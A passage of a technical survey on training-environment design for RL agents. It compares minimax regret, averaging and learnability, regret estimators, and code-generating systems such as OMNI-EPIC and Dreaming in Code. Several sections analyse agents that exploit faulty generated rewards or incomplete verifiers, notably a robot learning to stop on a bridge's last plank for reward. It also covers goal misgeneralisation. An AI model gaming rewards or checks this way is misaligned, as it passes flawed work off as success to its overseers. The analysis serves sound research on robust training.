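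Once the limit exceeds about 11, the adversary can put all its probability on the passwords, and the three policies tie again.

**Penalising distance from the prior.** Instead of a fixed limit, the adversary can pay a penalty for moving away from the prior w. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(μ‖w) = Σ μ(p) log(μ(p)/w(p)), which is zero when the adversary's distribution μ equals w. For a penalty of strength τ, the adversary's best score has a simple form:

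max over μ of {Σ μ(p) Regret(π, p) − τ KL(μ‖w)} = τ log Σ w(p) e^(Regret(π, p)/τ).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this identity for finite sets, with a general function in place of regret. Let Z be the sum on the right, and let μ* give each program the probability w(p) e^(Regret(π, p)/τ)/Z. The expression in braces then equals τ log Z − τ KL(μ‖μ*), which is largest when μ = μ*. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves the identity for bounded functions without assuming the set is finite, so its proof also covers infinitely many programs.

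As τ grows, the score approaches expected regret, and as τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the largest regret.

| τ | Score of A | Score of C | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.011 |
| 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.332 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.0036 |
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.00000005 |

A moderate penalty therefore separates A from C better than either extreme. At τ = 0.35, a training error of 0.01 is just small enough to exclude C. But the best τ depends on the passwords. At τ = 0.1, the adversary facing C puts 96% of its probability on passwords and less than 4% on the distinguishing maze. If the screen displayed the passwords and every policy entered them correctly, A would score 0 and C would score 0.43.

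The penalised score J also limits regret on each program. If the adversary puts all its probability on program p, the divergence is log(1/w(p)), and so

Regret(π, p) ≤ J + τ log(1/w(p)).

This bound grows much more slowly than ε/w(p) as w(p) shrinks. For a program with a weight of one in a million, a score of 0.01 at τ = 0.01 limits regret to about 0.15, whereas an expected regret of 0.01 sets no useful limit. But in the example, the passwords make J so large that at τ = 0.1 the bound for the distinguishing maze is 1.23, which is more than any policy could lose there.

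Small values of τ also make the score very hard to check, because a program too rare to appear in any sample can determine the result. At τ = 0.01, for example, a program with a regret of 1 contributes its weight times e^100 (about 10^43).

### Measuring regret against fewer policies

The passwords cause large regret because each program's benchmark is a policy that already knows the answer. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the set of options that defines regret to differ from the set the decision-maker chooses from. If only A, B and C define regret, none of them has any regret on a password, since all three guess equally well. The largest regret is then 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C, as in the second round of BLP, and the agent doesn't have to recognise which programs are locks.

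The result now depends on which policies are in the comparison class. Without A, the best return in the distinguishing maze is B's 0.1, and C's largest regret falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A class in which no policy pursues the intended goal well can therefore hide goal misgeneralisation. Adding the wrong policy is also harmful. Suppose we add D, which always enters one particular password and stands still in mazes. The largest regret of each of A, B and C rises to 0.999, on the lock that D's password opens. D's largest regret is 0.9, in the mazes, so MMR picks D from the four.

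Another option is to give the benchmark less information. In *Learning Against Nature*, the benchmark is an oracle that is given the process that generates the signals but has to infer the answer from them. A similar benchmark for programs might be given the fact that it faces a ten-symbol lock but not the password, so a policy that guesses would have no regret. The designer must choose carefully which programs to group together in this way. If the benchmark treats the two mazes as one group and averages over them, C's regret for the group is only 0.009.

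### Axioms that divide the rules

Dennis and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, designing training environments is the same problem as making decisions without known probabilities. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules for such decisions by the axioms they satisfy. Four axioms from this literature distinguish the rules discussed here.

| Axiom | Maximin | MMR | Average, equal weights | Average, fixed prior |
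|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a level changes no ranking | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the copies share the original's weight |
| Adding a policy does not change how the others rank | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bonus paid to every policy on one level changes no ranking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A policy ranks above any policy it dominates | No | No | Yes | If every weight is positive |

**Duplicate states.** *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example with two options and two states. The first option earns 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the second option earns 1 and 7. With equal weights on the states, the first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the second state is replaced by two identical states, the averages become 4 and 5, so the second option wins. The largest regret is 5 for the first option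 and 7 for the second in both versions, so MMR picks the first option each time.

New policies have the opposite effect, as they can change how the existing policies rank under MMR but not under the average. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has dropped a box of cupcakes and can continue, go back or pay to check the damage. The largest regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for continuing, so checking ranks higher under MMR. A new option then doubles the possible gain and loss from continuing. This raises the largest regret for checking to 14,999 but leaves it at 10,000 for continuing, so continuing now ranks higher. The new option has a largest regret of 20,000, so nobody following MMR would choose it.

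Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is uniquely best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. Their construction requires that gains and losses can be arbitrarily large, so a cap on returns makes this harder. If regret is defined against all possible policies, there are no new alternatives to add. Practical estimates of regret are still vulnerable, because a stronger antagonist or a new highest return raises the benchmark.

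The rules in between also have this problem. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of regrets and ignores changes to irrelevant options is equivalent to minimising expected cost. Weighted and penalised minimax regret are not equivalent to minimising expected cost, so changing an irrelevant option can reverse their choices. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as the behavioural sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity.

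Comparing policies two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose three saved versions of an agent earn (0, 0.5, 1), (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) on three levels. If the version with the lower maximum regret wins each comparison, and regret is measured only against the other version in the pair, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain the bonus axiom, under which a payment unaffected by the choice should not influence it. Maximin violates this axiom in the maze example. If every policy received 0.5 in the unsolvable maze, A and B would have a lowest return of about 0.001 and C would still have 0, so C would no longer tie with them.

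Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy all the attractive axioms when probabilities are unknown. Suppose two policies earn (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two levels, so they tie by symmetry. They must still tie after the second level is copied, when they earn (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). A third policy that earns (2, 2, 1) ties with (1, 2, 2), because swapping the first and last levels turns one into the other. So (2, 2, 1) must also tie with (2, 1, 1), although (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1). The proof also assumes that ties carry over from one pair to the next and that adding a policy doesn't change how the others rank.

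A fixed prior avoids the contradiction if the copies share the original level's weight. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the first and last levels are no longer interchangeable. The designer still has to justify those weights.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that suitable sets of axioms single out either maximin or MMR, but only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap across states by more than a single point. The unsolvable maze violates this condition because every policy earns 0 there. When payoff ranges don't overlap, a rule can ignore all the bad states and still satisfy Milnor's axioms for maximin. A designer can therefore follow these axioms without letting unsolvable levels decide the choice.

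### Which rule suits which aim

BLP is the best choice for guaranteeing a minimum level of performance in every program of a known finite set, provided the agent can recognise the programs with irreducible regret. If it can't, the designer can measure regret against a class of competent policies, but the guarantee is then only as good as that class. Capping program length helps make the set finite, but the designer still has to deal with short password programs.

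Optimizing the average is suitable when deployment follows a known distribution. If the designer can name the rare cases that matter, it is simpler to give them a larger share of training than to add an adversary.

When deployment may differ from the prior by a limited factor, the adversary should face the same limit. This works only if the programs with irreducible regret have a small enough total weight that the adversary cannot put all its probability on them. If nobody can specify such a factor, a divergence penalty is suitable, but the designer should try several values of τ and check whether the ranking stays the same.

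Weighted minimax regret is best for a short list of distinct programs, each weighted by how much a failure on it would matter. It is a poor choice for generated code, where near-copies are common and splitting one program into many can hide a failure. Maximin makes sense only when absolute return matters more than regret and someone has already removed the levels on which no policy can succeed.

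## How systems that train on generated code score their environments

The rules for choosing a policy assume that its regret, or at least its average return, can be computed on every program. In practice, many systems can only estimate regret, and the main systems that train on generated code don't use it at all. They select environments that the agent solves about half the time or that a language model rates as interesting. Selecting environments this way can speed up learning, but the robustness theorems don't cover it.

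### Estimating regret when the best return is unknown

PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return as a stand-in for the best possible return. Replay methods such as PLR⊥ and ACCEL need no second agent. Their two most common regret estimates rely on the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the future return V from each observation o.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) records R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, and compares it with the critic's predictions:

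MaxMC = average over steps t of [R_max − V(o_t)].

Positive value loss (PVL) needs no such record. At each step it estimates the advantage A_t, which is how much better the rest of the episode turned out than the critic predicted, and counts negative values as zero:

PVL = average over steps t of max(A_t, 0).

Three hypothetical programs, each lasting one step, show how these estimates fail. The first gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin flip, whatever the agent does, and the critic correctly predicts 0.5. The second has a million buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1. Nobody has found that button, but the critic predicts 0.6 because the screen resembles an easier task. The third gives a reward of 1 for pressing a lit button. The agent always presses it, but the critic predicts only 0.8.

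| | Coin flip | Unsolved lock | Mastered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | About 1 | 0 |
| Antagonist's best of four attempts, minus the agent's average | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| PVL | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores are positive for the coin flip, although no policy could do better. A level with two buttons, only one of which gives a reward, would get the same four scores if both agents pressed at random. The two-button level has a true regret of 0.5, which a little practice would remove. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether the randomness comes from the program or from the agents' choices.

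MaxMC is especially vulnerable to lotteries because R_max never falls. If a program gives a reward of 1 in 1% of episodes whatever the agent does, the agent will probably have received that reward at least once after 300 attempts. R_max is then 1 and the critic predicts 0.01, so MaxMC is 0.99.

The unsolved lock has the opposite problem, because its true regret is close to the maximum but every estimate is zero or negative. Each estimate would be the same if no button gave a reward. A milder form of this error made ACCEL do badly in the Keys and chests task, where the agent's highest recorded return stayed too low.

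### Buffers full of mastered levels

In the third program, the estimates are wrong because the critic is too pessimistic. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found much the same problem in real training. They worked mainly with JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They took a trained agent, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with its learnability. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that solved levels often scored as high as useful ones.

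Their measurements of the training buffers show the effect. The figures are averages over training, and the highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, scored by PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| PLR buffer, scored by MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored by PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored by MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 0.01 | 0.69 |
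| Levels selected by learnability | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The levels in the regret-based buffers were hardly more learnable than random ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect this is because the critic cannot predict returns well when the agent sees only a small part of the level.

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains on these levels, in some settings mixed with random ones. To test robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every level. They then reran each agent on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first test would not count against it. On JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the full sample, but SFL did better on the worst levels. It also beat the regret-based methods on the worst levels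 of the three other benchmarks.

This test matches the theorems more closely than an average over hand-made mazes does, but it covers only levels that the generator produces fairly often. A level that appears once in a million draws has about a 1% chance of being among the 10,000 sampled.

Rutherford and colleagues also tried an idealised score of 1 − p, which is close to true regret, on levels they knew to be solvable. It did about as well as SFL. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because impossible levels scored highest. Training on high-regret levels therefore seems sound, and the weak point is how regret is estimated. Solvability is much harder to check for generated code than for a maze, where an algorithm can search for a path.

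### Why low learnability guarantees nothing

If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, so

learnability = p × regret.

The factor p is useful for training because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Rutherford and colleagues interpret the product p(1 − p) as the chance of a useful experience times the room for improvement. But the same factor gives a solvable level with p = 0 a learnability of 0, even though its regret is the highest possible. Levels with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both score 0.09, although regret is nine times as high on the first.

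A policy that fails on every level has a learnability of 0 on each of them, just like a perfect policy, so a bound on learnability implies no bound on regret. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats regret as serving the same purpose for environments as learnability does for tasks. That is reasonable if the purpose is to keep training productive, but only regret can support a worst-case guarantee.

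### A better estimate, and a game that reverses the result

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes an estimate of regret called maximised negative advantage (MNA). MNA gives a high score to a level where the agent reaches a promising position and then does worse than the critic predicted.

The estimate starts from a lower bound on regret that holds when the environment is deterministic and the critic is accurate. After each step of an episode, the rewards so far plus the critic's prediction for the rest give a total. The best policy can do at least as well as the highest of these totals, because it could repeat the same actions up to that point and then continue as the current policy does. Regret is therefore at least the highest total minus the critic's prediction at the start. MNA uses a smoothed version that compares the highest total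 with how the episode continued, and averages over all steps.

The bound fails when rewards are random. If the coin-flip program gives a reward of 1, the highest total is 1 and the initial prediction is 0.5, so the supposed lower bound on regret is 0.5, although the true regret is 0.

With the paper's smoothing setting of 0.95, MNA gives the unsolved lock a score of about 0.57, much closer to the true regret than the other estimates. But an impossible lock with the same screen would get the same score. MNA therefore assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved, which excludes the lock again.

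The paper tested the estimates in Minigrid mazes, in a version of those mazes where a locked door can block the way to the goal, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. It also introduced DEGen, a trained generator that builds each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which agents solved hand-designed levels they had not seen in training, averaged over eight training runs.

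| Method and score | Minigrid | Locked doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL, learnability | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR, PVL | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR, MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 96 | 93 | 49 |

In mazes with locked doors, few random levels require the key, and PLR with MaxMC or PVL did worse than training on random levels. PAIRED also did very poorly. Its antagonist trains on the same levels as the main agent, so neither learns to use the key and the generator gets no reward for levels that require it.

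In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. The paper suggests that MaxMC may be better when most solvable levels are already hard. Generated programs may or may not share this property, so an estimate's success in mazes is weak evidence that it will work for code.

Grid size also matters. On 21 × 21 grids with locked doors, PLR with MNA solved 43% and ACCEL 31%, compared with 80% for DEGen, which takes about four times as long to train.

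### OMNI-EPIC: interest and success

OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues' system, generates tasks without estimating regret. It keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model is given a few similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in plain language, and then a language model turns the proposal into code. If the code does not compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. If it still does not compile, the system discards the code and generates a different task.

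Next, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. An agent trains on each remaining task, and a generated function checks whether it succeeded. If the agent fails, the environment generator revises the task, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world. Tasks the agent still hasn't learned after a set number of revisions go into the archive as failures, which the model uses as examples of what to avoid.

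OMNI-EPIC writes code only for the PyBullet simulator, although Python could in principle express any computable environment. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a full version could also install, modify or write simulators. In their experiments, a wheeled robot with six actions trained on the generated tasks. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one as uninteresting.

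Each task also gets its own specialist agent, which starts from the policy for a similar task, so there is no single policy whose worst-case regret one could bound. Faldor and colleagues do not claim that their agents generalise across tasks.

The filter for interest is useful because the space of tasks contains endless trivial variations, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. But small variations often reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. The mouse that learned to run to the corner fails when the cheese moves, and a model that scores novelty may well classify the two mazes as the same task.

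### Dreaming in Code: learnability

Dreaming in Code, by Mitsides and colleagues, trains one agent for one target game, Craftax, using generated levels as stepping stones. Its archive records which level each one came from. To become a parent of new levels, a level must have a success rate p of at least 50%, and the agent must succeed less than 25% of the time on each of its existing offspring. The system picks among eligible levels with probability proportional to p(1 − p). A level that the agent usually fails therefore cannot be a parent, whatever its regret.

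The language model describes each new level in words before it writes the code. If the code crashes in a short trial run, the system discards it without attempting repairs, because repairs took too much computation for their benefit in early tests. The trial catches only early faults, so it would miss a crash at step 500 or an endless loop after a rare action. Because of the halting problem, no test can find every such loop.

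At least a fifth of training always takes place in the ordinary game. The rest is split between new levels and levels from the archive, where the system favours those with high learnability and those it has not used recently.

After two billion steps, the agents averaged a return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while no baseline agent ever defeated one. The baselines could choose only random seeds for the terrain, but the language model could also change starting equipment and combat rules, so the comparison measures the effect of the larger space of levels as well as the method of choosing from it.

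| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system, 235-billion-parameter model | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Choosing parents at random lowers return by only about two points, but it cuts the success rate against the gnome warrior to 0.6%. Feedback about the agent matters most, since the version without it did no better than ordinary training.

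Mitsides and colleagues note that a level would keep a high score forever if chance held its success rate near 0.5. They expect this to be rare in their system, where success depends mostly on skill, and suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing. That would help, but noise can be mistaken for progress. If a level's outcome is a coin flip, two successive estimates of its success rate, each from 100 episodes, typically differ by several percentage points.

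The agent's stated objective is expected return over the generated levels. Mitsides and colleagues make no claim about its worst-case regret.

### How much the language model adds

Two further experiments in Craftax help separate the benefit of generated code from that of a good curriculum. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with hand-written rules. Its system lists tasks from the game's fixed set of achievements, starts practice from progress the agent has already made, and adjusts the difficulty. With the same type of agent and about the same number of steps as Dreaming in Code, it reached an average return of 46.70 over three runs. This is higher than the published result for the 80-billion-parameter model but lower than the result for the largest one.

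The rules rely on detailed knowledge of Craftax, so the approach would be harder to transfer to a new game. Still, the results suggest that much of the gain comes from practising the right skill from the right starting point, however the levels are produced. The deepest floors of the dungeon remained unsolved.

Zhu and colleagues also ran versions of Dreaming in Code with a 14-billion-parameter model. In those runs, tasks that the agent failed when it first trained on them rarely led to further practice. Only 7.5% of them became eligible as parents, compared with 58% of the tasks it passed.

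In one experiment, they added rules that allowed a task only after the agent had reached a 30% success rate on each of its prerequisites. Success at entering the gnome mines never rose above 20% in their first runs, so 27 of the game's 67 achievements could not be chosen as targets. Average return was nearly the same with the extra rules (44.0) as without them (43.9), so an evaluation that reported only average return would have missed that success against the gnome warrior was 1.6% with the rules and 15.1% without.

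### Training environments for language-model agents

Systems for coding and tool use have an advantage over robot simulators because a program can often check the result of a task directly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Self-Challenging agents, which pair each generated task with an executable verification function. The agent's reward depends only on whether its work passes this check. Such a pass-or-fail reward suits both learnability and the success theorem, but an incomplete check can reward incorrect work. For example, a verifier for a sorting task that tests only whether the output is in order would accept an empty list.

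*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) lets the model being trained redesign its own environment. After each stage of training, the model reads summaries of its behaviour and its failures on validation tasks, then proposes a configuration for the next stage that is meant to improve the future policy as much as possible. The model sets the distribution of training tasks but does not write or pick individual examples.

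Such a model can respond only to failures that appear in those summaries. If no validation task separates the proxy goal from the intended goal, the model has no evidence that it should add tasks that do.

### What the filters remove

None of the code-writing systems above selects levels by regret. Their filters also change the set of levels that any later claim would cover.

| System | How it favours levels | What it removes or avoids |
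|---|---|---|
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model judges interest | Code that still fails after five repairs, and tasks it judges uninteresting; it simplifies tasks the agent fails |
| Dreaming in Code | p(1 − p), and time since last use | Code that crashes in a short trial; levels the agent usually fails cannot be parents |
| SFL | p(1 − p) | Mastered levels and levels the agent never solves |
| PLR or ACCEL with MNA | Estimated regret | Levels the agent has never solved |

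Removing code that crashes does little harm to a guarantee, since the designer can exclude such programs from Θ in advance. Removing levels because the agent fails them does more harm, since Θ then depends on the policy being judged. In the OMNI-EPIC run described above, success is 100% on the tasks the archive lists as learned, but 73% on all 22 tasks agents trained on. A claim about worst-case regret needs a set of levels that the designer fixed before training, including the ones that proved too hard.

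An easy improvement would be to keep the unsolved levels in a separate list and retry them later with a stronger agent or a different method. Any level solved on a retry is one where the earlier agent had high regret that the estimate missed.

### When the reward is generated too

Language models can write good reward functions. Eureka, for example, writes reward code and revises it using training statistics. *Weights or Skills* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But Eureka tries many candidates for each task. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that results vary widely and that the average candidate fails, so their system needs several runs to find a good one. Their system also derives its performance measures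 from the task description, so a misreading of the description could affect both the reward and the test of the reward. A system that generates thousands of levels can seldom test this many candidates for each one.

Regret is then measured against a reward that may be wrong. Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge within 1,000 steps. The generated code gives a reward of 0.001 for every step the robot spends on the last plank and ends the episode when it steps off at the far side. Reaching the last plank takes 20 steps.

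| | Generated return | Measured regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Stop on the last plank | 0.981 | 0 | 1 |

True regret here is based on a return of 1 for crossing and 0 for anything else. An adversary that maximises measured regret will keep giving this level to a robot that crosses correctly until the robot learns to stop on the plank. Minimax regret training therefore favours faulty rewards whenever the fault gives a high return to a policy that behaves wrongly. If 5% of generated rewards have such faults, a policy trained on random levels meets them 5% of the time, but an adversary could choose them almost every time.

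If the errors are small, the guarantee survives. Let Û be the return under the generated reward and U the return under the intended one, and suppose they never differ by more than e for any policy on a level. Then

true regret ≤ [max Û + e] − [Û(π) − e] = measured regret + 2e.

With e = 0.05, a measured regret of 0.1 implies a true regret of at most 0.2. But this requires a bound on the error for every policy, including strange ones that nobody has tried. In the bridge example, e is 0.999 for the robot that crosses.

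OMNI-EPIC has the model write a separate success function as well as a reward. For the bridge, this function might test whether the robot has passed the far end, which would catch the robot that stopped. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is harder to exploit because the agent does not train on it. The check agreed with human judgements 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. They also tried models that judge success from images, but found them not yet accurate enough.

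Errors in the check also distort learnability. If a faulty check reports success in 30% of episodes whatever the agent does, the level scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the system keeps selecting it.

Mitsides and colleagues let the language model choose a goal only from combinations of Craftax achievements, which the game itself detects. The model can still choose an unhelpful goal, but it cannot write code that miscounts success. At first, agents ignored the level's goal and collected the easy rewards that the game gives for things like eating. This made feasible levels look too hard, which also misled the language model. The researchers therefore added a large bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

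### Convergence on a finite list of levels

Monette and colleagues come closest to connecting a practical training method with a theorem. Their algorithm, NCC, reaches an approximately stationary policy, meaning that small changes to the policy bring little gain. The proof requires a fixed, finite list of levels, episodes of limited length, bounded rewards and a policy that gives every action a minimum probability.

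The bound on the number of training steps depends on the number of levels, N. It grows with the cube of a smoothness constant that is at least αN, where α is the strength of the reward for spreading probability. For large N, doubling the number of levels therefore multiplies the bound by about eight. Going from a thousand levels to the 1,048,576 passwords of 20 symbols multiplies it by about a billion. With infinitely many programs, there is no bound.

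Stationarity can also be a very weak property. For example, an agent that chooses each symbol of a fixed 20-symbol password by a coin flip has about a one in a million chance of opening the lock. Changing any one of its 20 probabilities hardly helps, and the gradient with respect to all of them has length about 0.0000085. The policy is therefore stationary to within 0.00001, but its regret is 0.999999 because another policy could enter the right password every time.

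The theorem applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one. NCC also departs from the theorem's assumptions in practice. It usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, so the list is not fixed, and it often scores levels by learnability, for which Monette and colleagues have no convergence proof. They extend learnability to games without a clear line between success and failure by using the spread of returns on a level. They reduce the score if the level's average return is far from that of other levels, because levels where the agent did very badly often had widely varying returns.

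Experiments with NCC leave open whether regret or learnability is the better score. On XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid-world tasks with varying rules, NCC improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability. On Minigrid's small mazes, where the best return can be calculated exactly, NCC with true regret did far better than every other method on the worst solvable levels. But generated programs rarely come with a way to calculate their best return.
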